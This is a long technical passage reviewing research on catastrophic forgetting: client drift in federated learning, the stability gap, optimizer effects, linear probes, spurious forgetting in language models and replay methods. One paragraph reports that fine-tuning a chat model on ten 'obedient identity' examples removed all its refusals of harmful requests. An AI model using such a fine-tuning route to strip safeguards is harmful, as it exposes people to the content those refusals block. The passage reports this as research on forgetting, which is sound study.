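These experiments show that gradient descent does not always erase old learning when data are non-IID. They fit the objective-mismatch account if the batch objective covers a long enough stretch of the stream. A single task omits most of the classes, but fifty consecutive tasks include nearly all of them. A network whose weights change slowly enough can learn from the whole stretch.

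They do not show that networks remember data that never return, or even that regular returns are always enough to prevent forgetting. Lesort and colleagues separately trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then on other classes with scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the original five collapsed between visits, even when they returned every fifth task. After one pass of retraining, however, accuracy on them was higher the more often the network had trained on them before, so some benefit of the earlier visits had survived even though it wasn't visible before retraining.

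### Data divided between machines

In federated learning, the old data still exist on other machines, but the local copy of the network can't train on them. *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (Shoham, Avidor and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a parallel version of learning tasks in sequence. The number of local steps between averages corresponds to block length.

The true objective is a weighted average of the machines' losses, $L = \sum_i q_i L_i$, where $q_i$ is usually machine $i$'s share of the data. If every machine takes a single gradient step on all its data before the server averages the copies, the result is

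$$\sum_i q_i\,(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_i(\theta)) = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

which is exactly one step on the true objective. With more local steps, each copy computes its later gradients at weights that have already moved towards its own minimum. Researchers call this movement client drift, a "client" being one of the machines.

Drift can change where training ends up. Suppose two machines share a single weight $w$ and have equal shares of the data. The loss is $\tfrac12w^2$ on one machine and $2(w-1)^2$ on the other, so the true objective is lowest at $w=0.8$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and one local step per round, repeated averaging settles at 0.8. With 10 local steps it settles at 0.78, and with 100 at 0.61. If each machine trains to convergence, the server averages 0 and 1 and gets 0.5. The second loss is steeper and should count for more, but its steepness no longer affects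 the average once both machines have reached their own minima.

Machines also differ in how many steps they take, because some are faster or hold more data. Jianyu Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that plain averaging then minimises the wrong function, a problem they called objective inconsistency. Suppose the two losses are $\tfrac12w^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, so the best compromise is 0.5. If the first machine takes 10 steps per round and the second takes 50, averaging settles at about 0.81, because the machine that takes more steps gets more weight than intended. Wang and colleagues' remedy, FedNova, corrects for this by rescaling each machine's update before averaging.

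*Learning Critically* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the forgetting directly by splitting the CIFAR-10 photographs unevenly between machines and testing the network on all the classes equally. In most rounds, the local copies did worse on average after training than the shared network, and the gap was larger when the split was more uneven. On one machine, the local copy did much better than the shared network on the two classes most common in its own data. Local training improved performance on the data it used and reduced it elsewhere, as happens when a network is trained on a sequence of tasks.

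Frequent averaging would limit this damage, but sending the weights back and forth is slow and uses a lot of bandwidth. Shoham and colleagues divided MNIST between 96 simulated devices so that each had at most two kinds of digit. Plain averaging took 106 rounds to reach 95% accuracy with 10 local passes through the data per round, and 76 rounds with 50. The longer local training reduced communication by about a quarter but raised the total passes on each device from 1,060 to 3,800.

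## Forgetting when the objective is right

Networks can forget an old task even when the batch objective includes its loss, so leaving that loss out is not the only cause of forgetting. Experimenters can test this by keeping all the old data and mixing them with the new data in every batch. The batch gradient is then correct on average for the true objective, as in ordinary shuffled training. Networks trained this way usually end up good at both tasks, but many first get much worse at the old one.

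### The stability gap

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named this temporary drop the stability gap in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. Researchers had mostly missed it because they tested a network only after it finished training on each task, and by then much of the lost accuracy had come back. De Lange and colleagues tested after every update. One of their networks learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks while replaying a small store of old examples. It finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged only 0.5%, so its accuracy on nearly every earlier task had fallen almost to zero at some point.

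The gap appeared with replay, a projection method and several penalty methods, and it grew as the tasks became less alike. When the MNIST digits were rotated by a further 10° for each of three tasks, the average lowest accuracy was 94.3%. Steps of 80° reduced it to 69.2% but reduced final accuracy by only 6.6 points.

All these methods approximate the old loss, so approximation errors might have caused the gap. Hess and colleagues tested this with full replay. They kept every old example, drew equally from each past task for every batch and gave all tasks the same weight in the loss. They preregistered their main experiments. In one benchmark, Domain CIFAR-100, a network sorts photographs into 20 broad categories, and each of the five tasks brings a new class from every category. Accuracy on the first task still fell steeply whenever a new task began, and then recovered.

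Hess and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how a network minimises its objective as well as which objective it minimises. They tried to remove the gap by adding GEM, a projection method that alters updates likely to raise the loss on old tasks. These are the results for full replay with several passes through the data:

| Benchmark | Lowest accuracy | Final accuracy | Lowest with GEM | Final with GEM |
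|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 86.7% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 42.9% | 52.4% | 42.2% | 52.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 22.5% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 16.5% |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 16.5% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

GEM helped slightly on the rotated digits, made no real difference on Domain CIFAR-100 and did much worse on the other two. When the store of old examples was limited, GEM raised final accuracy on the digits from 91.9% to 93.7% but lowered it on Domain CIFAR-100 from 48.6% to 23.9%. A-GEM, a version that needs less computation because it compares each update with a single average gradient for all the old tasks, made almost no difference.

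Accuracy on an old task can also rise during later training, so the difference between the lowest and final accuracies does not measure the depth of the gap. When the networks saw each new example only once, the lowest accuracy on Domain CIFAR-100 was 35.5% and the final accuracy was 49.8%, a bigger difference than in the table, yet the step-by-step curves showed no clear gap. The evidence for the gap is therefore the sharp dip in the curves from the longer runs. The single-pass runs also used a learning rate ten times lower and stopped well short of convergence, so the gap seems to depend on how the network trains.

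This forgetting also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) used two simulated balancing problems. The three tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each scrambled the network's inputs differently. After each switch to a new task, the networks trained on all the tasks so far, in equal proportions. With each of four learning algorithms, performance on old tasks dropped sharply after at least one switch and then partly or fully recovered. The drops persisted when the researchers stopped clearing the optimizer's memory and the stored experience at each switch.

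### Why the first joint steps do damage

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by looking separately at the gradients of the old and new losses. The gradient of the old loss is close to zero at a switch, so including that loss hardly changes the first updates. It pulls the weights back only once they have moved. On Split MNIST, the gradient from replayed examples was indeed very small just after a switch. So replay preserves performance on old tasks partly by relearning them.

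The two-weight example has the same pattern. Its old loss is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, its new loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2$, and training starts at $(1,0)$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights follow the sum of the two losses downhill according to

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = -(w_1-1)-(w_1+w_2), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = -(w_1+w_2).$$

The solution for $w_1$ is

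$$w_1(t) = 1 - \frac{e^{-0.382t}-e^{-2.618t}}{\sqrt5}.$$

The old loss peaks at about 0.038 at $t=0.86$, when $w_1$ has fallen to 0.725 and the gradients of the two losses with respect to $w_1$ cancel. After that $w_1$ rises again and the old loss returns to zero, but it does not drop below 0.001 until about $t=6$. Recovery is much slower than the initial damage because the sum of the losses is steep in one direction and shallow in the other. The sum falls the whole time, from 0.5 to 0, so gradient flow is correctly minimising the right function even while the old loss rises.

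Smaller steps would not prevent this, because the steps here are already infinitely small. Giving the old loss ten times as much weight lowers the peak to about 0.003 but does not remove it, because the old loss's gradient is zero at the start regardless of its weight.

A better path exists, since the old loss would stay at zero if only $w_2$ moved. Gradient descent does not take it because lowering both weights reduces the total loss faster at first. A-GEM's rule would nearly follow it. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary descent on the summed loss lets the old loss reach 0.041. A-GEM would leave the first step unchanged, because the old gradient is zero. It would then block any further fall in $w_1$, so the old loss would never exceed 0.005. In this example, a single stored gradient identifies the one sensitive direction exactly. Deep networks have many sensitive directions and noisy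 gradients, which may be why the same rule had so little effect in Hess and colleagues' experiments.

### New data from the same distribution

The gap can occur without a new task. In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training photographs into two random halves. They trained a network on one half, typically for 100 passes, and then continued on both halves together. Accuracy on separate test photographs fell from 89% to 74% before recovering. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 65% to 38%. The networks needed roughly 3,500 to 4,500 updates to consistently exceed their earlier accuracy again. The drop was larger when the first stage of training used a smaller share of the data.

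Both halves contain the same classes, so the gap here can't come from new classes disturbing old classes that looked similar. Kamath and colleagues recount that researchers first explained the gap this way. *Chunking* (2023) also finds sudden drops when the data come in successive portions of a single distribution, and concludes that the gap doesn't require a shift in distribution.

Kamath and colleagues don't offer a new explanation. The network had already fitted the first half of the photographs, so their gradient was small and the new photographs dominated the updates. This is probably part of the cause, but it can't be all of it. The new photographs are a fair sample of the same kind of data as the test photographs, so on average a small enough step to fit them should also lower the test loss. The damage more likely comes from steps that are too long or too noisy for the sharply curved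 region where the network starts. This fits their observation that each early update improved the network's answers on its own batch while test accuracy fell.

They also drew a straight line in weight space between the network before the new data arrived and the network at the end of training. Networks along this line had a low loss, whereas the actual training path went through a region of high loss. Pusch and colleagues found similar lines for two of their four algorithms, but for the other two, performance dropped along the line as well. When the loss stays low along the line, the network could have reached the same end point without the drop in performance. This doesn't provide a way to train, because drawing the line requires knowing the end point in advance.

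### Single examples in shuffled training

Ordinary IID training can also lose information about particular examples. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* using privacy attacks, which try to determine whether a network was trained on a given example. They added unusual examples to the training data that a network could get right only by memorising them, then continued training without them and repeated the attack over time.

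The attacks became steadily less effective. In a speech recognition network, planted phrases became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 updates of their removal. In a language model with 110 million parameters, planted strings of random tokens became as hard to guess as strings the model had never seen within 10,000 updates. Difficult examples and those the network had seen many times took longer to forget.

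Jagielski and colleagues prove that random sampling can cause this kind of forgetting in a simple task, estimating the mean of normally distributed data. With a single number to estimate, the learner is the running average from earlier, $w \leftarrow w + \eta(x-w)$. Suppose two copies start from the same $w$, but the first example is $v$ for one copy and $-v$ for the other. After $k$ further steps on random data with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected values of the two copies differ by

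$$2\eta v(1-\eta)^k,$$

while the random data have given each copy a variance of

$$\eta^2\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(1-\eta)^{2j}.$$

An attacker who sees the final $w$ has to detect the difference against this random variation. Every term in the sum is at least $(1-\eta)^{2k}$, so the squared difference divided by the variance is at most $4v^2/(k\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as $k$ grows. With $\eta=0.01$ and $v=\sigma$, the difference is 1.98 standard deviations after one step, 0.60 after ten and 0.11 after a hundred. The theorem gives a similar bound in any number of dimensions.

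The randomness of the later examples hides the trace of the first one. An attacker who knew the whole dataset and the order of the batches could rerun the training with and without the first example and compare the results. In an experiment with a simple classifier, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 passes through the data.

These results challenge the objective-mismatch account less than the stability gap does. The planted examples were never repeated, so the later batches omitted their loss, as happens with every example in a single pass through a very large dataset. If the true objective is the average loss over the distribution, the later batches are fair samples of it, and forgetting the details of one odd example may not raise that average. If it is the average over the particular examples the network has seen, the later batches omit some of them even when the data is shuffled.

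Sanati and colleagues measure something broader, the loss of consistency described earlier. They let a network predict the answers to a series of inputs, train it for $k$ updates on answers drawn from its own predictions, and compare its expectations about future data before and after. In simplified notation, the propensity to forget is

$$\Gamma_k = D\big(q_{\text{before}}\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{after}}]\big),$$

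where $q$ is the probability the network gives to each possible future, the average is over the possible self-generated answers, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are.

In small networks trained on regression, classification and generative tasks, $\Gamma_k$ was above zero and changed during training even though the data distribution stayed the same. In reinforcement learning on a simulated pole-balancing task, it fluctuated chaotically throughout training. Sanati and colleagues also varied network size and momentum, a technique that adds a fading sum of past gradients to each update. Forgetting increased with momentum, but the network learned fastest at a momentum of 0.9, where forgetting was well above zero.

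For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on answers drawn from its own predictions averages zero. Under plain SGD, $\Gamma_k$ can therefore come only from the uneven effects of noisy steps. Momentum adds a more direct cause, because gradients left over from earlier data keep moving the weights even when the current data's gradient averages zero. Neither cause involves a missing term in the objective. But $\Gamma_k$ does not measure the loss on earlier data, so a positive value does not show that performance on that data got worse.

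### The same objective with different optimizers

The choice of optimizer has a large effect on the stability gap. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) trained networks with full access to old data and changed only the optimizer. On Split MNIST, plain SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam all finished at about 99% accuracy, but their average lowest accuracies on earlier tasks were 95.9%, 72.5% and 71.0%. On Split CIFAR-10, these lows were 68.7%, 52.8% and 63.5%. But on Domain CIFAR-100, plain SGD did slightly worse than the other two on this measure, so momentum doesn't always deepen the gap.

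Momentum can temporarily increase forgetting, as the two-weight example shows. Each step is now the learning rate times a running total $v$, updated by $v \leftarrow 0.9v + \nabla L$. A steady gradient builds up to ten times its size in $v$, so a learning rate of 0.01 is comparable to 0.1 without momentum. Training on the summed loss still ends at $(1,-1)$, but the old loss peaks at 0.098 instead of 0.041 along the way. After 11 steps, a plain gradient step would raise $w_1$, but $v$ keeps lowering it for another six.

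Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues designed an optimizer that multiplies the network's weights by a shared factor that rises when the network's predictions are uncertain. It raised the average lowest accuracy to 97.6% on Split MNIST and 79.5% on Split CIFAR-10. Versions that held the factor constant or adjusted it using only the latest batch also had small gaps, but they learned new classes less well, so a small gap can mean only that a network is learning slowly.

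Optimizers also differ when training omits the old data. Ratcliff briefly tried momentum in his 1990 experiments and saw only small differences. Ashley and colleagues tuned each optimizer to finish their sequence of tasks as quickly as possible, and concluded that plain SGD often causes less forgetting than newer optimizers, especially Adam. But their results on retention and relearning showed that the ranking depends on how forgetting is measured.

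Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each weight matrix's update to have about the same strength in many directions. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau, 2026) compared it with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The experiments trained small LoRA add-ons to a language model on four text classification tasks in turn, without any data from earlier tasks. Accuracy just after learning each task averaged about 83% with both optimizers. By the end, the earlier tasks had lost 9.7 points with AdamW but only 2.7 with Muon. Muon's updates were almost as large as AdamW's, but each spread over about seven directions instead of one or two. On eight more varied tasks, forgetting was below one point with either optimizer, so Muon's higher final accuracy there came from learning the tasks better.

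Muon does not generally cause less forgetting than Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) finds that it causes more when fine-tuning changes all the weights of an Adam-trained model, and that LoRA reduces the problem. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports less forgetting when further training uses the same optimizer as the original training. But in the experiments of *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), Muon and AdamW changed the weights very differently, and neither systematically caused more forgetting. That paper found the change in the model's output probabilities more informative about forgetting than the size of the change in its weights. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that the effect of the original optimizer depends on how much data the model was first trained on.

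Differences in starting loss can also distort such comparisons. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), the models trained with variants of SGD forgot least, but they started with a clearly higher loss, so they had less performance to lose.

### The end of training and the path to it

A defender of the objective-mismatch account can reply that it explains where training ends, not the path it takes. The two-weight network ends at $(1,-1)$ when trained on the summed loss, and ends with an old loss of 0.125 when trained on the new loss alone. Hess and colleagues' results on Split CIFAR-100 also fit this reply. Both networks went through a gap, but final accuracy was 32.2% with full replay, which gives a better estimate of the old loss, and 22.8% with 100 stored examples per class.

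The reply works best when the objective has only one minimum. The new loss in the two-weight example has a whole line of minima, and which one training reaches depends on the optimizer. If the learning rate for $w_2$ is nine times that for $w_1$, training on the new loss alone ends at $(0.9,-0.9)$. The old loss there is 0.005, 25 times lower than before, even though the batch objective still omits it. Sincari and colleagues' comparison of AdamW and Muon is a similar case in a real network. So omitting the old loss makes lasting forgetting possible, and the optimizer helps determine how much occurs.

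The path training takes also matters in practice if people use a network while it learns, or if the next task starts before the network has recovered. De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the data stream could deliberately cause such drops in performance.

But the reply is also weaker than it needs to be, because the missing old loss affects the path as well. At $t=0.86$, the old loss peaks at 0.038 under joint training, but it has already reached 0.084 under training on the new loss alone. Kamath and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 65% to 38% when training continued on both halves of the data, and to 20% when it continued on the new half alone.

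## Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or only out of reach

A fall in accuracy on old data doesn't always mean that a network has lost what it learned, since accuracy often comes back after a stability gap. Such a fall has at least three possible explanations. The weights may no longer hold the information. The hidden layers may still carry it, while the output layer no longer turns it into the right answer. Or the network may still be able to do the old task but respond as if the input called for a different one, for example by summarising a text that it should translate.

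The two-weight example illustrates the first two. Suppose the old task is to return an input $x$ unchanged, and the network outputs $w_1x$. Training on the compatible new task leaves $w_1$ at 0.5, so every old answer is half as large as it should be. Multiplying the output by an extra weight of 2 would correct them all. Training on the contradictory task leaves $w_1$ at 0, so the output is zero for every input and no output weight can recover $x$.

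Researchers have four main tests for telling these cases apart, and each has a weakness:

| Test | What it changes | What success suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer (linear probe) | Output layer only | Hidden layers still separate the old classes | Features learned from other tasks |
| Different prompt | Input only | The network can still do the task | Hints in the new prompt |
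| Retraining on some old items | Usually all weights | The other old items are still stored | A rule that all the items follow |
| Relearning speed | Usually all weights | Earlier training left something behind | A task that is easy to learn anyway |

### Linear probes

To apply a linear probe, researchers freeze the hidden layers, train a new output layer on labelled old examples, and test it on other old examples. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used this method to argue that hidden layers forget much less than the drop in accuracy suggests. If later training only reordered the hidden units, the old output layer would fail even though no information had been lost.

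They trained a network on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with a separate output layer for each task. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% just after learning it to 20.8% at the end, but a probe still reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide finished with about the same ordinary accuracy, 21.2%, but its probe reached 70.5%. The extra width had preserved more useful features, which ordinary accuracy did not show.

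In a second experiment, they split CIFAR-10 into two tasks and probed the network at several depths. After the network trained on the second task, its accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 63.6%. The accuracy of a probe on the last stage fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, and the accuracy of a probe on the first stage rose from 63.5% to 64.6%.

These figures also show that probes are hard to interpret, because a high score may have little to do with memory. A probe of the network's first stage did as well on the old task as the whole network did after forgetting, even though that stage computes simple features that suit almost any photograph. In the two-weight example, a network that had never trained on the old task but happened to start with $w_1=0.3$ would also pass the test, because the probe would learn an output weight of 3.3.

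Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, added the missing control by comparing a network trained on 19 tasks of five Mini-ImageNet classes each with one trained on the same sequence minus one task. Just after the sixth task, a probe for that task scored 13.2 points higher on the network that had trained on it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was 1.0 point, no larger than the measurement error. For the first task, the advantage shrank from 23.4 points to 0.1. Almost all of the final probe accuracy could therefore have come from training on other tasks.

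They also propose measuring forgetting relative to what the network gained from a task. With $a_{k,t}$ again standing for accuracy on task $k$ after training on task $t$, relative forgetting is

$$\frac{a_{k,k}-a_{k,t}}{a_{k,k}-a_{k,k-1}}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 70% before the network trains on a task, 85% just after and 71% later. It has lost 93% of the 15 points it gained, although a 14-point drop is small compared with a collapse in output accuracy. Measured as a share of the gain, the hidden layers forgot about as much as the output, except on the first few tasks, where the network was learning features that later tasks would also need. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, and probe accuracy again fell quickly to its pre-task level, even on examples the network had memorised.

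This loss also hurts performance on new tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and combined the features of all the copies. On a task outside the sequence, a probe of the combined features scored 36.5 points higher than a probe of an untrained network, while a probe of the single network that had kept training scored 24.9 points higher.

Probes remain useful for checking whether a change in output reflects a change inside the network. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods for making a trained network forget one class of CIFAR-10 photographs. Several reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear probe could still recognise it well. The paper compares these networks with one retrained without the class, and treats probing as a useful but incomplete check.

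Information that is out of reach may also fade with time. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call damage that a probe can repair "shallow" forgetting and the loss of separable features "deep" forgetting. In their theory, once a network fits the new data completely, its updates stay within the directions that separate the current classes. Whatever is left of an absent class lies in other directions, where only weight decay acts. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the weight decay is $\lambda$, the average signal for that class shrinks to

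$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n$$

of its size after $n$ steps. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.005$, half of it is gone after about 14,000 steps. Weight decay also stops the features of the new classes from growing too large, which helps to keep the old ones separable, so its overall effect can go either way.

In their experiments, pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting. However, the researchers measured deep forgetting as an absolute drop in probe accuracy, and a probe may be accurate on a pretrained network even for a task the network has never trained on.

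### Spurious forgetting in language models

Changing the prompt is a cleaner test than using a probe because it leaves every weight unchanged. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities that a language model seems to have lost. Their explanation is that the model has to infer from the prompt which task to do, and further training biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. However, failing to find a prompt that works doesn't show that the ability is gone.

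Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to the task. In one experiment, they started with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. Further training on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This recovery is weak evidence that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is simple enough that a capable model might learn it from ten examples anyway.

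Their main experiment is more convincing. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 invented people, giving six facts for each, such as a birthday and an employer. The model then learned to answer questions about the same people (Task 0) and afterwards about 20,000 new ones (Task 1). Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1, then later rose to about 20%.

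To test whether the model still held the old facts, Zheng and colleagues copied it at many points in training. They trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of Task 1 scored 96%. The facts were random, so learning one person's birthday could not have taught the model anyone else's. These scores required the whole answer, while the ordinary score required only the first token, so comparing the two understates the recovery.

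The retraining still used questions about 50,000 people, which is far more than a hint. The model had also learned the facts during its first stage of training, and Task 0 taught it only how to answer questions about them. So the experiment shows that a model can lose a recently learned way of using its knowledge while keeping the knowledge. It doesn't show that facts learned during fine-tuning are equally safe from being erased.

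The weight changes support this reading. The first 150 steps of Task 1 moved the weights in nearly the same directions as Task 0 had, and the gradients for the two tasks pointed in opposite directions, as if the early steps were undoing Task 0. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar split in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers first learned sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then trained on sequences that left out some of its rules. The new training quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the internal representations deteriorated only after much longer training.

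### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old facts came back without a probe, a new prompt or any old data. They again used invented people, but split the possible answers to each question into two halves. A small transformer learned about 2,000 people with answers from the first half (group A) and 2,000 with answers from the second (group B), then trained on 500 new people.

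When the new answers came from both halves, the model's recall of both old groups declined slowly. When they came only from group B's half, recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the same new people, and then declined slowly.

A simplified model suggests why. Questions about the same attribute resemble each other, so the hidden activity for one fact overlaps with the activity for others. Early in the new training, nearly every example pushes the network towards the same half of the answers. If $\alpha$ is the overlap between two facts and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new loss with respect to the hidden activity, the activity $h$ for every old fact changes at a rate of about

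$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

The errors specific to each new fact mostly cancel in this average, leaving a common shift that favours group B's half of the answers for every question. Similarly, training without a class lowers that class's score on every image.

Transformers also rescale their hidden activity to a fixed length. If a fact's signal has length $\sigma$ and the common shift has length $s$ at right angles to it, the signal makes up $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ of the total length. A shift three times as long as the signal reduces this share from 100% to 32%. The signals for different old facts differ from one another as they did before, so the facts are still stored, but they no longer determine the answer.

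The common shift weakens the new facts' signals too. This lowers the loss on the new facts at first, because the network's initial guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the network has learned the right answers, weakening those signals raises the loss, so gradient descent undoes the shift, and the old facts return as a side effect. Without the rescaling, the simplified model never recovers. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline at the end.

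In the small transformer, subtracting the average change in the output scores for group A removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on 422 facts that it could already recall. Its recall of those facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined as it was trained on invented people with random employers and cities. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. According to Palit and colleagues, the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and gradient descent never reverses it.

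To check whether the old facts were still there, researchers removed the strongest single direction from the total change in each weight matrix of the transformer blocks. This largely reversed the collapse for the invented people and restored most of the missing old facts in the product experiment. Removing a random change of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones.

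The evidence from pretrained models comes only from OLMo, and the two kinds of new facts differed in more than their predictability. Palit and colleagues expect the recovery to be weaker on real data. A common shift can't explain every case either, since undoing the shared drift of the output embeddings did little for the models that Han, Song and Park trained on Korean.

### Recovery of items left out of retraining

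Retraining a network on some of the items it has forgotten can also bring back others. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network on 100 random pairs of patterns and then on five new pairs, which made it worse at recalling the old ones. They then retrained it on some of the old pairs. Early in this retraining, the old pairs left out improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when only ten of the 100 were retrained.

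The effect has a geometric explanation, which is easiest to see in a network with one linear output. Suppose later learning displaces the weights by $v$ in a random direction. Two old items have input patterns $a$ and $b$, both of length 1, with $a\cdot b=c$. The displacement causes errors of $a\cdot v$ and $b\cdot v$. Relearning the first item removes the part of $v$ along $a$, so the error on the second becomes

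$$b\cdot v - c\,(a\cdot v).$$

Relearning one item reduces the squared error on a second item by a fraction $c^2$, averaged over random displacements. For random patterns of zeros and ones, $c$ is about 0.5, so the error falls by about a quarter.

This works because a single displacement caused both errors. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) proves that relearning has the opposite effect when forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero. Each answer then falls short of its target by a fixed proportion. If the targets are random, the error on one item carries no information about the error on another, and correcting the first disturbs the second. In the example above, the average squared error on the second item rises by a fraction $c^2$.

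Some of the improvement could also come from a pattern that all the items share, which a network could learn without having seen them before. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) separated this generalisation from the recovery of old knowledge. In networks with hidden units, items left out of the retraining recovered even without generalisation, and they recovered more when retraining moved the weights further back towards their old values. Zheng and colleagues' test on invented people applies the same logic to a much larger model.

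Even training on unrelated items can briefly improve performance on forgotten ones. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, repeated Hinton and Plaut's set-up but followed the five disturbing pairs with five more new pairs instead of old ones. After one pass, performance on the original pairs had improved in 241 of 380 runs. After the fifth pass, it was better in fewer than half. In a space with many dimensions, moving the displaced weights in a straight line towards an unrelated target usually brings them slightly closer to their original position at first. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, which may be why the effect was weaker than the geometry predicts.

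Larger networks can recover old material more reliably if the data follow a fixed cycle. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, on 100 news articles in the same order five times, with ten steps on each article. On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until around the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. When the researchers shuffled the other 99 articles on every pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article returned.

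The effect was much stronger in models with at least 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million. It also appeared in models that started from random weights, though less strongly, and in some image classifiers. Yang and colleagues call it "anticipatory" recovery, but the model may not be predicting the next article. Training on an article helped the one before it nearly as much as the one after it, so the model may have come to use shared features for neighbouring articles in the cycle. Training on the last few articles would then also help with the first. This explanation depends on the articles repeating, so it gives no reason to expect a model to recover material that is never repeated.

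### Overwriting and the missing loss

The batch objective omitted the old loss in all of these experiments on sequential training, so the objective-mismatch account fits them. The account applies whether the network has erased an old fact or merely stopped producing it, because the true objective depends on the network's answers and either change raises the old loss.

The lack of a loss on old data doesn't imply that new learning overwrites old knowledge in the weights, though people often describe forgetting that way. That description is wrong for the first 150 steps of Zheng and colleagues' Task 1 and for the collapse in Palit and colleagues' experiments, where most of the old facts were still in the network. It fairly describes the slow decline that followed that collapse, and the features that Hess and colleagues could no longer find with probes.

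The recoveries also show that leaving the old loss out of the objective doesn't determine whether that loss rises or falls. The loss on Yang and colleagues' first article fell while the batches contained only other articles, which is the case of a positive dot product in the single-step inequality.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats the survival of old information as a sign that interference may not be a fundamental problem, but acknowledges that this survival doesn't solve the problem. The experiments on invented people and known facts give this view some support in pretrained language models. Hess and colleagues' control experiment counts against it in image networks trained from scratch, since almost nothing specific to an old task was left to recover.

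## Replay and weight penalties as estimates of the missing loss

Replay and penalty methods put an approximate version of the old loss back into the objective. They minimise

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\hat L_{\text{old}}(\theta),$$

where $\hat L_{\text{old}}$ is an estimate of the old loss that doesn't require the full old dataset, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. In replay, the estimate is the loss on a sample of old examples. In a penalty method, it is a formula for how much a change in the weights or outputs would cost. An exact estimate would turn training back into descent on the true objective, although a stability gap could still occur along the way.

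### Replay step by step

Replay needs a buffer, which is a store of old examples, usually of a fixed size. It also needs one rule for choosing what to store and another for choosing which stored examples go into each batch. In the version that Verwimp and colleagues study, a training step goes like this:

1. Take 10 examples from the current task.
2. Draw 10 examples at random from the buffer.
3. Take one SGD step on the loss over all 20.
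4. Update the buffer, giving every task so far an equal share of the space.

Replay gives old examples a nonzero probability $p_i$ in the expected batch gradient, but that probability may not match their weight in the true objective. During the fifth task, half of each batch is new, so the new task has a weight of 1/2 and each of the four old tasks has a weight of 1/8. If the true objective counts all tasks equally, each should have a weight of 1/5. Multiplying the replayed loss by four would make the five weights equal.

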